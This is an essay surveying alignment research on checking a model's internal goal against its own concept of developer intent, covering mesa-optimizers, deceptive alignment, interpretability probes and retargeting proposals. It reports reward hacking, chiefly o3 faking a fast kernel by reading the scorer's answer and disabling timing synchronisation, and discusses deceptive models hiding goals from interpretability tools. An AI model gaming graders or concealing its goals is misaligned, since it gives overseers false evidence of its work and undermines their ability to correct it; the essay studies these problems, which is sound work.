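# Checking a model's internal goal against its own concept of what developers intend

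## The internal goal, developer intent and the missing standard

Modern AI models are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers run a training procedure that changes the weights a little at a time so that the model's outputs score better on some measure. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". A model trained this way may pursue something its developers never intended and still behave well in every test they thought to run.

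Interpretability, the study of what networks learn and how they compute their outputs, could in principle let developers look for a model's goal directly instead of guessing at it from behaviour. If they found it, they would still need a standard for judging whether it is the right goal. One proposal is to use the model's own concept of what its developers want, which a capable model probably already has.

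### A coding agent and a slow program

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run commands as well as write text. Suppose that its developers, during training, give it a slow program and ask it to make the program fast. A grader (the process that scores a model's output, here an automatic one) runs the new version on some test inputs, compares the results with the correct ones and turns the running time into a score. Training then strengthens whatever led to high scores. It is easy to run together four things in this picture:

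- Developer intent is what the people who build the model actually want it to do. Here they want a program that does the same job in less time, on whatever inputs people will later feed it.
- The grader's score depends on less than that: the time this grader measured and the outputs it compared, on the inputs it happens to hold.
- The model may represent both of these. Somewhere in the network there may be information about what the developers want from a speed-up (the intent concept), and also information about what the grader checks.
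- The internal goal is whatever inside the model selects its actions by their expected results. It might be a faster program or a higher score. It might also be something that appears in neither the request nor the score, such as getting the task over with in few steps.

In practice, a model can score well without doing what its developers intended. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a case very close to the example. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast kernel, a small program for a graphics chip. o3's code searched the running scorer for the correct answer it had already computed, and returned that answer. The code also switched off the synchronisation step that the timing depended on, so the kernel appeared to run almost infinitely fast.

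METR then asked o3 whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" 10 times out of 10. On another optimisation task, METR added prompt instructions such as not to cheat or to solve the task in the intended way. These made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. So a model can correctly judge what people want without that judgement determining its actions. This is only indirect evidence about the model's concept of developer intent, because METR examined o3's answers rather than its internal concepts, and asked about users rather than developers. On some tasks, o3 also reliably judged its cheating to be in line with what the user wanted.

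When the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a model that pursues the score behaves the same as one that pursues the intended result. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what a model believed. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty; in the other, the preferences were swapped. Then they gave both copies a task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. They ran this experiment on snapshots of o3 from a training run without safety training. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader favoured completion, and 9% of the time when it had learned the opposite. For an early snapshot, the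 figures were 40% and 24%. The model's beliefs about the grader therefore influenced its behaviour more as training went on. The experiment measures this influence through behaviour and does not identify which part of the network makes the choice.

### Internal goals and mesa-optimizers

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced much of the vocabulary for this problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching. The training procedure is an optimizer, which they call the base optimizer, and its objective is the base objective. If the trained network also runs such a search, they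 call it a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word for "below") and its objective the mesa-objective. Programmers write the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever objective training found that performed well.

An example from the same paper shows how the two can differ. An agent is trained to get through mazes, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in training happens to be red, so the goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" receive identical rewards, and training does not favor either one. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may head for a door or, just as competently, for the red objects.

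Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two gaps. The outer alignment problem is the gap between what the programmers intend and the base objective, which in the running example is the gap between a program that is really faster and a good score. The inner alignment problem is the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. Checking the model's goal against developer intent spans both gaps, since it compares what the model pursues directly with what the developers want, without reference to the score.

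Their paper also distinguishes internalization from modelling, and the whole proposal depends on this distinction. Internalization happens when training pushes a model's goal towards the base objective until the two agree robustly. In modelling, the model adds information about the base objective to its picture of the world and uses it for prediction, but its goal stays the same. They worried that a model of this kind might behave well during training only to keep its goal from being changed. The same distinction applies to developer intent. A network can contain an accurate concept of what people want and a goal that differs from it, in which case the concept and the goal can be compared within the same network.

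Researchers dispute whether today's models run anything like an explicit search, so it helps to have a looser definition of a goal that doesn't depend on the answer. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) sets three conditions for planning towards internally represented goals. The model represents outcomes that its behaviour could influence, represents predictions about which plans lead to which outcomes, and consistently uses both to choose actions that it predicts will bring about some favoured set of outcomes, which is its goal. A network could meet these conditions without having a separate "objective" component, so the definition applies more widely but the goal is harder to find. The paper leaves open how far existing models plan in this way.

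### Reading and changing what is inside

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The activations are what the network computes about that input, using weights that stay the same from one input to the next.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's activations. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a coding agent's activations to tell whether it was cheating as it wrote code. Combined with simple features of the finished files, the probes scored a cheating attempt higher than an honest attempt at the same problem in about 99.7% of comparisons. (The agent's instructions openly permitted shortcuts; under a neutral prompt it took them in only 0.9% of runs.) A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses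 it. Barez and colleagues single out the inference from presence to use as one that researchers must handle with care.

Steering tests whether a model uses a representation. Researchers add a direction to the activations, or suppress one, and see whether behaviour changes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports an experiment on an earlier variant of the model, which in some coding environments internally represented that something would grade it, mostly without stating this. When Anthropic steered against that representation, the model did less of certain things that graders seemed to reward, such as drawing attention to its own good conduct, and its reward fell. The effects were mainly on presentation, but the experiment showed that a representation of the grader influenced what the model wrote, which a probe alone could not have done.

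Fine-tuning is further training of a model after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict large amounts of text. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant. Anthropic, for instance, aims to make the model behave in line with the values in a written constitution. Researchers also use fine-tuning in experiments, as Højmark and colleagues did with their invented documents.

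### Why a goal comes without a standard

What o3 did with the kernel is usually called reward hacking, which *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, describes as obtaining reward without accomplishing the intended task. Although the definition mentions intent, people routinely apply it without looking inside a model, because the task provides a standard. For example, in code optimisation, *SpecBench* (2026) counts an edit as reward hacking if it improves the public metric, which the agent can see, without improving a private metric hidden from the agent.

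Program speed is a good test of how far such rules apply. In *PERFOPT-Bench*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents programs that were correct but slow, and some of the resulting speed-ups looked implausibly large. One agent had studied how the benchmark's validator ran the program and rewritten the code to suit those conditions. The outputs could still be correct, and the measured time really was short. Cui and colleagues used hidden tests, measurement logs and expert review of the agents' actions to identify and reject such results, but they concede that these are hard to distinguish from legitimate optimization. Tuning a program to one known workload can be sound engineering, so whoever sets the task must say whether the program should be fast on that workload alone or on a whole family of workloads.

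Even so, people who look at the same evidence mostly agree. Jiang and colleagues defined a shortcut relative to the designer's objective, "a general solution that passes the hidden tests". They gave a language model the problem, the code and the test results, and had it label the agent's attempts. A second language model agreed on 95.9% of the attempts it examined, and humans with AI assistance agreed on 97.0% of a sample of 305. The probe could then be trained on those labels, so its standard came from outside the agent.

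Suppose an interpretability tool finds the component in the coding agent that ranks possible edits and so decides which one the agent makes. The developers want to know whether it ranks edits by how fast the program will be or by how fast it will look to the grader. The two rankings may be nearly identical on the training tasks. There are also no labels, because nobody has a collection of components already sorted into those that match what the developers meant and those that don't. Højmark and colleagues had a similar problem when validating their method. They could test it on models they had deliberately trained to please a known party, but they write that for a new model "we have no ground truth".

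More examples alone would not remove the difficulty, because developer intent is a fact about people, and only some of it is written down, in task descriptions, hidden tests and documents like Anthropic's constitution. Developers have never had occasion to settle other parts, such as whether they would accept a faster program that rounds its results slightly differently. The written part is in words or code, whereas the component is a pattern of numbers in a coordinate system that this one network developed in training. A hidden test can check a program, but it can't take a direction in activation space as input. The grader's own rule is fully written in code, but it is the wrong standard, because a goal that matched it perfectly would be the goal of an agent that games the timer.

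Translating the goal into English for developers to read might not show whether it matches their intent. Anthropic uses natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into short descriptions, but it warns that the descriptions sometimes contain fabrications. Even an accurate description could be too coarse. "Make the program fast" fits both the intended goal and the timer-gaming one, and a description long enough to separate them would have to cover cases that its readers haven't thought about.

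### The proposal and its three questions

The proposal takes the standard from inside the model. A model that serves people well has to predict what they want. Ngo and colleagues argue that assistants benefit in training from understanding what behaviour humans typically want from them. Højmark and colleagues expect any capable model to have strong reason to represent its user, its developer and its grader, and to represent them more precisely as models improve. If so, the coding agent already has a concept of what its developers mean by "make it fast", probably richer than any test suite. That concept is in the same network as the agent's goal and is encoded in the same kind of numbers, so one could compare the two directly. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* goes further and suggests rewiring the model to pursue such a concept, whereas the check only tests whether the goal and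 the concept already agree.

To run this check, developers would have to decide which concept to use. The network may have one representation of what developers want and a similar one of what they would praise or a grader would score highly. Telling them apart is related to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model to report what it knows when humans cannot check the answer. Developers would also have to decide which goal to test. The agent may pursue different things in different settings, and a component that affects its choices might encode a fact about the program or a habit from training rather than a goal.

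A model's internal goal can match its concept of what developers intend even when both are wrong. Suppose training tasks had rewarded programs that were fast only on the test inputs. The model might have come to pursue that kind of speed and also to represent it as what its developers want. Comparing the two would then reveal no problem. To catch this kind of shared error, the developers would need evidence about their intent from a source other than the model.

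## Proposals to use the model's own concept of intent

The idea has developed mostly in posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked online forums for AI safety research. Most of these posts propose making the concept the model's goal, not just checking the goal against it. A check would need many of the same parts, so much of the argument about these plans also applies to checking.

### Pointing the search at a concept

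In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth published *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. People kept proposing complicated safety schemes, he complained, and then adding that the schemes would work far better with great interpretability tools. He argued that developers who had such tools could skip the schemes and take three steps:

- Find the model's internal concept of whatever they want it to pursue, such as human values or the user's intention.
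- Find the internal search process that the model uses to choose its plans.
- Rewire that search, or set its input, so that it looks for plans that achieve the concept.

Wentworth calls this "Just Retarget the Search". For the coding agent, the developers would find where the agent represents what they mean by a fast program, and make it use that representation to rank its edits.

The plan rests on two assumptions. One is that natural abstractions exist, meaning that many different systems trained or evolved in the same environment end up with roughly the same internal concepts. Wentworth's standard example, repeated in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), is a gas in a box. The molecules collide chaotically, so any uncertainty about their motion grows until only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume are still useful for predicting the gas. Any observer predicting the gas,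 whether human, alien or AI, will therefore end up using those quantities.

An AI might naturally form a concept of a gas's energy, but it is less clear that it would form one of what people want. One reader of the 2025 post objected that concepts such as love and humour may depend on the kind of mind that has them, and so may come naturally to humans but not to an AI. In 2022, Wentworth guessed that "user intention" would be easier to express in a model's internal language than "human values". Later that year, in *The Plan 2022 Update* (2022), he adopted the main position that which targets a model can naturally express is an empirical question, and that the answer should largely decide which target developers choose.

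A commenter on that update argued that "do what I mean" would be a good target, because any advanced system constantly has to turn short, high-level descriptions into something more detailed and so probably has concepts for doing this. Wentworth basically accepted the argument but left open how safe a target it would be.

The second assumption is that the model contains a search process that can take different targets. In *What’s General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, Wentworth gives the example of Benito, whose job has included building a prototype of an office, finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. Humans can work out how to do such varied tasks, so something in them must accept new targets. Wentworth expects trained models to have a similar process, but Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, replied that this is probably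 false of the systems that matter.

Wentworth himself listed several difficulties. Finding the concept would probably be more like writing the target in the model's internal language than picking an item from a list. Developers would have to redo the retargeting during training, while the search was still half-formed, or they might end up with a misaligned model before they retargeted it. He also did not think the plan was robust enough to try on a superintelligence, because aiming such a system at a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. In his view, the plan removes the inner alignment problem completely but leaves the outer alignment problem, because someone still has to choose the right concept.

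How close to right does the concept have to be? *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) contains a simple bound. Let U(x) be how good a plan x is by the developers' real standard, let V(x) be how good it is by the target in the model, and suppose that the two never differ by more than ε. If the model picks the plan x* with the highest V, while the best plan by the developers' standard is y*, then

U(x*) ≥ V(x*) − ε ≥ V(y*) − ε ≥ U(y*) − 2ε.

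The developers lose at most 2ε, so a slightly inaccurate target does little harm, provided that V stays close to U for every plan the model might consider. Wentworth's counterexample is a Soviet nail factory. When planners judged it by the number of nails, it made huge numbers of thumbtacks, and when they switched to weight, it made big useless chunks of metal. An intent concept that fits ordinary programs well but strange ones badly would fail similarly, because a strong search is likely to find the strange ones.

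At the end of 2025, retargeting the search was still Wentworth's central plan among a range of possible ones. He saw the theory of natural abstraction as the main bottleneck. He and his collaborators had a first mathematical piece of that theory and were still looking for the next. The first piece describes which information about a system is repeated in many of its parts.

### Attaching value to a concept

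Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, proposed a different mechanism in 2023 in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, and RL is reinforcement learning, which trains a system by strengthening whatever behaviour earns rewards.) His proposal is for a future system with two main parts. One part generates thoughts, including possible plans. The other, a value function, scores each thought as attractive or unattractive, and the system acts on the plans that score well.

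Byrnes compares his plan to someone hearing from their greatest hero that the moon is wonderful, after which anything that involves the moon seems more appealing to them. Developers would deliberately do something similar to the AI. They would first let it learn from human language until it had a concept such as "human flourishing". Then they would evoke the concept, for instance by showing the AI a video in which someone says the words, and record which activations went with it. Finally, they would edit the value function to give those activations a very high score. In *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes*, Seth Herd describes this last step as setting the weights from the learned representation to the part of the system that evaluates.

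The activations might represent a person saying "human flourishing" in a video, rather than human flourishing itself. Byrnes would try to rule this out by studying when the activations occur and what they connect to. He says he did not choose "I am being helpful and accepting correction" as his example because developers would have to catch the AI being sincerely helpful to find that concept, and they could not tell from its behaviour whether it was sincere. The concept of developer intent looks easier to evoke because it is about what other people want, which a model can think about while reading their instructions, whether or not it intends to follow them.

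Byrnes called the plan mediocre and said he did not know whether it would lead to a good future. He designed it for brain-like systems, which do not exist yet, and expects language models to stop improving before they become AGI. In the comments on the post, however, he said the plan could become directly relevant to language models if developers made them more like reinforcement-learning agents. Reinforcement learning is now a standard part of training coding agents, although these agents don't necessarily have a separate value function to edit.

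### Selecting a goal from what the model knows

In 2024 Seth Herd put both plans in a category he called "goals selected from learned knowledge". In ordinary reinforcement learning, developers try to build a goal by rewarding examples of good behaviour. In Herd's category, the system first learns about the world by whatever method works best, and developers then choose one of its learned representations as its goal.

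Herd compares the difference to teaching an alien what kindness is without a shared language. You could show the alien many examples of people helping each other, but it might pick up a related idea such as charity, with a negative connotation. If you could read its mind, you could wait until it was thinking of kindness and signal "that!". Herd also argues that learning from prediction produces richer concepts than learning from reward, because a reward is a single number, while a wrong prediction can be compared in detail with what happened.

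The third proposal in the category doesn't require interpretability. A language model agent understands language, so developers can select a goal by stating it in words. Herd's preferred goal, from *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, is "do what I mean and check". The AI works out what its instructions mean and confirms this with people before acting. With this goal, developers don't have to specify human values precisely, and people can correct the AI as it becomes more capable. Herd leaves Anthropic's method of training with a written constitution out of the category because it instills the principles through reinforcement learning.

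In the later *Problems with instruction following as an alignment target*, he still considers instruction-following easier than giving an AI good values of its own, and more likely to be what developers attempt, but he now expects it to be harder than he once thought. *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover* describes a problem directly relevant to the check. In a language model agent, only some kind of tag distinguishes the user's goal, as the main one, from the subgoals the agent sets itself. An agent that reasoned carefully about its goals might notice that the tagged goal was not really its top-level goal, and that it was unsure what its top-level goals were.

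Stating a goal in words may not change an agent's internal goal. In a mild example from METR's experiments, instructing o3 to solve a task in the intended way hardly reduced its cheating. To learn whether stating the goal changed the internal one, developers would have to examine what drives the agent's choices and compare it with what the words mean.

### Installing a goal and checking one

A commenter in one forum discussion described such a comparison as a series of questions for an interpretability tool. The first questions are whether the system is an agent, whether it contains a general-purpose search that it aims at problems, and what concepts it uses. The next are whether one of those concepts is something like what humans want, and whether another is a psychological model of how to get a thumbs up from raters. The commenter then asks, "Is the search aimed at the second one?" Answering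 that question would not involve changing the model.

Installing a concept as a model's goal and checking the model's existing goal against that concept make different demands, though people often discuss them as though they were the same. To install a new goal, developers have to edit the model without damaging its abilities. Byrnes considered giving every concept except the chosen one a value of zero, and concluded that a real system would probably need to place value directly on useful steps, such as recharging its battery, because it can't work out their usefulness each time. A check doesn't change the values the model learned in training.

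Checking also needs only a weaker form of Wentworth's second assumption. One critic of his post gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with shortcuts for telling which positions are likely to win. If someone told Stockfish to have as many pawns as possible instead, those shortcuts would be useless, and making new ones might require a new learning process. An AI whose goal developers had replaced could be much less competent for the same reason. A check only requires the search to have a current target that developers can identify, such as winning in Stockfish's case, even if the search would work poorly with another target.

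Checking is harder in one respect, though, because developers have to read the model's existing goal accurately enough to compare it with the model's concept of intent. Developers installing a goal need to know where it goes, but they don't need to understand the existing one, because they will overwrite it. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues that developers could align an AI if they fully understood its world model, the part that represents how things are, and that this is much more achievable than also understanding its goals and reasoning. Even if that is right, understanding the world model would give developers only the intent concept, and they would still have to read the goal to check it.

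Both uses depend on finding the right concept. Wentworth points out that developers have to pick out the correct structure in the network and also describe the human concept precisely enough to tell whether the structure matches it. If they mistook the model's concept of approval for its concept of intent, installing it as the goal would produce a model that seeks approval, and checking the goal against it would pass a model that already sought approval.

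Shah also criticised the original plan, retargeting the search, for depending on very good interpretability tools. Even weak tools could help in debate, where two AIs argue in front of a judge, if one AI could show that its opponent was thinking about making pathogens. Retargeting the search can't use such partial information. A check might be able to use some of it. For example, evidence that an agent ranks its edits partly by what the grader can see would worry its developers even if they couldn't read its whole goal. They would need far more evidence to conclude that the goal was the one they intended.

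Goodfire's *Intentional design* describes a third possibility, intervening while the model is learning. Goodfire, an interpretability company, wants to put more intelligence into backpropagation, the calculation that determines how each weight should change. It compares this change to moving from selective breeding to genetic engineering. One aim is to align the training process itself. This approach is therefore closer to installing a goal than to checking one, although developers might still want to check the result.

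### Concepts that come before goals

Much of the hope for the check rests on models learning human concepts before later training shapes what they pursue. In a 2025 essay, Joe Carlsmith notes that a model has to learn early on what people mean by concepts such as helpfulness and honesty in order to predict the human writing used in pretraining. Carlsmith contrasts this with human evolution, which favoured whatever spread our genes but could not have made our ancestors want to spread their genes as such, because they had no concept of genetic fitness. Carlsmith thinks a model's motivations are more likely to be built from human concepts because it already has them when the later training begins.

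He adds the usual rejoinder, "the genie knows but doesn't care". A genie can understand a wish perfectly and still grant it in a way that ruins the person who made it. Similarly, an AI can model what its developers intend without internalizing it as a goal.

The rejoinder barely weakens the check, which needs only the first half of Carlsmith's argument, that the model has the concept. If a model forms its concept of what people want while learning to predict text, it also does so before any grader has rewarded it for gaming a timer, so those rewards don't shape the concept at first. Later training can still change it, and a model won't learn everything that one group of developers wants from one coding agent by reading human writing in general.

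Carlsmith's evidence is only suggestive. Interpretability researchers often find representations that humans can recognise, but he warns of serious selection effects. Representations that nobody recognises are presumably less likely to appear in papers. He also thinks it quite plausible that the motivations of current models, where they have any, would look very strange to us if we understood them. If so, a model might have a concept that humans can recognise but a goal that they have no word for.

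Carlsmith asks for less than Wentworth does on one point. He thinks developers should aim for AIs that follow instructions safely, and that these AIs can have somewhat strange or flawed motivations as long as they reliably refuse to do things like deceive people or resist shutdown. This makes developer intent a more forgiving standard than human values as a whole, because developers who remain in control can correct mistakes. But the motivations Carlsmith cares about most apply to actions rather than results. A coding agent might refuse to tamper with a timer no matter what it expected to gain, and a check of only which results the agent favours would miss this.

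### Hidden goals and the timing of checks

One reader of Wentworth's post objected that deception would remain a problem, because a deceptive model would try to hide its goals from interpretability tools. Developers would have to deal with this unless their tools were impossible to fool. The objection is stronger against checking a model's goal than against successfully installing a new one, which would replace the hidden goal. A check depends on what the tools find, so a model that could disguise its goal as the intended one would pass.

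Another commenter replied that developers should run the tools continuously, or nearly so, from the start of training, so that they could see a goal as soon as it appeared and before the model could hide it. The commenter conceded that this seemed very expensive. Byrnes also relies on acting early. He hopes that an AI will understand the chosen concept long before it is willing and able to undermine its developers' plans or disguise its thoughts, and he would make the edit in between.

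A check would also need such a gap, and the goal would have to be formed enough by then to be read. Carlsmith's argument gives some reason to expect the concept to form early, but there is less reason to expect a readable goal early, because a model may acquire its strongest goals late in training, when it is also most capable. Højmark and colleagues found something similar in o3, whose beliefs about the grader influenced its behaviour more in the late snapshot than in the early one.

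A result from early in training can also go out of date. Byrnes returned to this problem in *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, where he wrote that his plan had "severe issues" that might not be solvable. Developers would plant a desire in the AI at one moment, and the AI would then keep learning and extend its concepts to new situations. Byrnes did not know whether the desire would still be a good one much later. When developers check a model's goal against its intent concept, either one could later shift in this way. A coding agent whose goal matched its intent concept in the middle of training might later learn about a kind of hardware on which faster programs give slightly different answers. Its goal and its concept of what the developers want could extend to that case differently, so the developers would have to compare them again. Unlike repeated editing, repeated comparison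 would not alter the model, and the developers could do it as often as their resources allowed.

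## What a match or a mismatch would show

An obvious objection is that the check is circular, because it uses one part of a model to evaluate another and the same training produced both. How much this matters depends on what developers conclude from a match or a mismatch. They can work out what to conclude before they have any tool for reading goals.

The check compares the model's internal goal with its concept of what developers intend, but the developers want to know whether that goal agrees with what they actually intend.

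### Four cases

Suppose for simplicity that any two of these either agree or don't. Four cases matter most:

| Case | Does G agree with I? | Does C agree with I? | Accurate result | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | Yes | Yes | Match | The model rightly passes |
| Goal wrong, concept right | No | Yes | Mismatch | The check catches the bad goal |
| Shared error | No | No | Match | The check misses the bad goal |
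| Goal right, concept wrong | Yes | No | Mismatch | False alarm |

In the first case, the coding agent ranks its edits by how fast the program will run on the inputs people later give it, and it knows that the developers want this. In the second, it also knows this but ranks its edits by the grader's timer. In the third, the agent's goal and its concept of what the developers want share an error, so it pursues speed on the test inputs and believes the developers want that. In the fourth, the agent pursues speed on the inputs people will later use but wrongly believes that its developers care only about the benchmark, perhaps because so many of their tasks came with one.

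The table leaves out the case in which the model's goal G and its concept C are wrong in different ways. A mismatch would then be a correct warning, but changing the goal to fit the concept would only replace one wrong goal with another.

All of these cases assume that the model has an intent concept. METR points out that in a well-known older example of reward hacking, the AI played the boat-racing game CoastRunners without any general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant it to be played. A system like that has no intent concept to compare its goal with.

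The kernel that o3 faked looks like the second case, since o3 said afterwards that its plan went against the user's intention. The tasks on which o3 reliably judged its cheating acceptable look more like shared error. METR suggests that models may see some tasks as a game where unconventional solutions are part of the challenge, which would be a mistake about what people want. But when METR presented a task as helping scientists with research with real-world consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts. METR concedes that the scenario was obviously contrived and that o3 might act differently if it believed the stakes were real.

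### An example with invented numbers

How far a match should reassure the developers depends on how likely each case was beforehand. Suppose that they start with probabilities of 0.60, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05 for the four cases, in the order of the table. Suppose also that their tool is good but imperfect: it reports a match with probability 0.9 when G and C agree, and with probability 0.1 when they differ. These numbers are invented. The overall probability of a match is

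0.60 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1 + 0.15 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.70.

Dividing each term by this total gives the new probability of each case after a match. The same method works for a mismatch and for a perfect tool:

| Case | Before the check | After a match | After a mismatch | After a match from a perfect tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Goal wrong, concept right | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0 |
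| Shared error | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Goal right, concept wrong | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0 |
| **Total probability that the goal is right** | **0.65** | **0.78** | **0.35** | **0.80** |

A match raises the probability that the goal is right from 0.65 to 0.78, mostly because it nearly rules out the second case. But it also raises the probability of shared error from 0.15 to 0.19, because a model with a shared error produces a match as reliably as one with a good goal.

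Better interpretability hardly helps with this. Even with a perfect tool, a match raises the probability that the goal is right only to 0.80. "All agree" was four times as likely as shared error before the check, and it is still four times as likely after a match, however accurate the tool is. To change that ratio, developers need evidence about their intent that doesn't come from the model. If such evidence had moved 0.10 of the starting probability from shared error to "all agree", a match from the imperfect tool would leave the goal with a 0.91 chance of being right, compared with 0.80 for the perfect tool without that evidence.

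A mismatch doesn't prove that the model's goal is wrong. In the example, there is still a 0.35 probability that the goal is right and the mismatch arose because the tool misread the model (0.20) or the model's concept was wrong (0.15). The developers would have good reason to investigate, but not to immediately retrain the model towards its own concept.

The starting numbers are also based on the assumption that the concept is more likely to be right than the goal. If the second and fourth numbers were swapped, the goal would have a 0.80 chance of being right before the check, and a match from a perfect tool would leave it at 0.80. Four out of five mismatches would be false alarms. The check is therefore useful only if models tend to understand what people want better than they pursue it.

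*How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the transcript of a talk, gives a reason to expect this. Early in training, a model gains most from understanding the world, while a roughly right goal, like "reach something red" in the maze with red doors, does nearly as well as the correct one. So the model's picture of the world may soon contain more information about its task than its goal does. The talk's example of this emphasis on understanding is that developers spent far more compute on pretraining than on fine-tuning. That example is weaker now that leading laboratories are scaling up reinforcement learning massively, as Højmark and colleagues write.

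### Three forms of apparent alignment

A model can do well in training for different reasons. Hubinger and colleagues describe three forms that a model might take after long training on varied tasks has made it very good at the base objective:

- In internal alignment, training adjusts the goal itself until it robustly agrees with the base objective.
- In corrigible alignment, the model learns about the base objective as part of its picture of the world, and training changes its goal to "point to" that information.
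- In deceptive alignment, the model also learns about the base objective, but it keeps a different goal and performs well so that training will not change that goal.

The talk illustrates them with an analogy by Buck Shlegeris about people who follow the Bible. Jesus Christ follows it because he wants the same things as God. Martin Luther wants to find out what the Bible requires and then do it. Blaise Pascal would rather be studying mathematics, but he follows the Bible to the letter because he doesn't want to go to hell.

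All three kinds of model behave the same in training. In an internally aligned model, the goal G and the intent concept C are separate representations that happen to have the same content, and nothing ensures that they stay the same. Hubinger and colleagues note that such a model has no incentive to change its objective when it learns more. If the coding agent read a new guideline from its developers, C would change but G might not, in which case the two would no longer match.

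In a corrigibly aligned model whose goal points to C (its concept of what developers intend), a match follows almost automatically. The match confirms that the goal points to C but gives no evidence that C is right. If C is wrong, the goal shares the error. But improving C also improves the goal, so developers could correct this model just by giving it better information about what they want.

Deceptive alignment depends on the model planning around its own training. Hubinger and colleagues give a toy example of an agent on a small grid. The base objective is to reach corner A, but the agent's goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will run five times, and training can modify it only after each of the first two runs. If it goes to B on the first run, training changes its goal to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times.

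"Risks from Learned Optimization" argues that deceptive alignment requires three conditions. The model's goal must extend beyond the next update to its weights. The model must know that training is selecting it for some objective, and roughly what that objective is. And it must expect the threat of modification to end eventually.

The check is best suited to catching deception. A model that tried to deceive its developers without knowing what they wanted would make mistakes, and training would probably change it. A successful deceiver should therefore have an accurate concept of what its developers intend and a different goal, which is the mismatch the check can detect. Behavioural tests are weakest in this case, because the model behaves well whenever it thinks it has to.

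Hubinger and colleagues' condition, however, concerns the base objective, which may differ from what the developers intend. A coding agent, for example, could satisfy a grader perfectly while knowing only what the grader rewards. But they also point out that programmers are part of the threat to a deceptive model, since they can shut it down or decide not to deploy it. The model would then have a reason to learn what its developers want as well as what the grader rewards.

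### The concept as a goal and as a means

Deception also makes the check easy to misread, because a deceptive model still uses its concept of what developers intend. For each task, a deceptive coding agent works out what the developers mean by a fast program and then plans how to give it to them. A probe would find the concept active during planning, and suppressing the concept by steering would make the programs worse. An agent that really wanted what its developers want would produce the same results, so neither result shows that the concept is the goal.

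Both agents use their concept of what the developers intend when they plan, but only the aligned agent has it as a goal. The aligned agent considers a plan good because the developers get the program they wanted. The deceptive agent gives them that program so that they will leave it unmodified and it can pursue something else later.

Højmark and colleagues make the same distinction about graders. A terminal reward-seeker treats the grader's approval as an end in itself, while an instrumental one seeks approval to protect another objective. Their measure doesn't separate the two, since either kind of model would change its behaviour when it learned that the grader had different preferences. An experiment on beliefs about developers would have the same limitation. If researchers taught a coding agent that its developers preferred short programs, it might write shorter programs either because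 it cared about the developers or because it wanted them to keep using it.

Changing a different belief could in principle distinguish the two. Suppose the agent became convinced that training was over and that nobody could modify it or switch it off. An agent that pursued its intent concept as a goal would still write the fast program, but a deceptive agent would no longer have a reason to. Højmark and colleagues similarly argue that an instrumental reward-seeker has no reason to keep satisfying graders who can no longer affect anything it cares about. But researchers would have to convince the agent of this, and a capable agent might suspect a test.

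Conversely, finding the grader's preferences active in an agent's planning would not show that the agent was pursuing a score. An agent whose goal is a truly fast program may think about the grader to learn whether its program has bugs.

The invented example shows how much confusing a means with a goal would weaken the check. Suppose the tool treated an active intent concept as a match, and so reported a match with probability 0.9 in the second case too. After a match, the probability that the goal is right would then be 0.63, slightly lower than the 0.65 before the check.

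### Two kinds of circularity

The complaint that the check is circular combines two problems. The goal and the concept come from the same training, so they may share errors. Developers also need some standard of their own to decide which of the model's concepts counts as "intent".

Philosophers have long debated a version of the first problem. Coherentists hold that a belief is justified by how well it fits with a person's other beliefs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* explains, they must answer the isolation objection by showing why agreement within a system should tell us anything about the world outside it. The philosopher C. I. Lewis compared agreeing beliefs to witnesses who are not very reliable but who independently tell the same story. Their agreement can make the story highly probable, because witnesses giving false accounts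 would be unlikely to pick the same story from the many they could have told.

Lewis added that each witness must have some credibility to begin with. Suppose two reports are independent, meaning that any connection between them is due to whether the story is true. If each report alone makes the story more likely, the two together make it more likely still. But if neither report alone changes the story's probability, the two together don't change it either.

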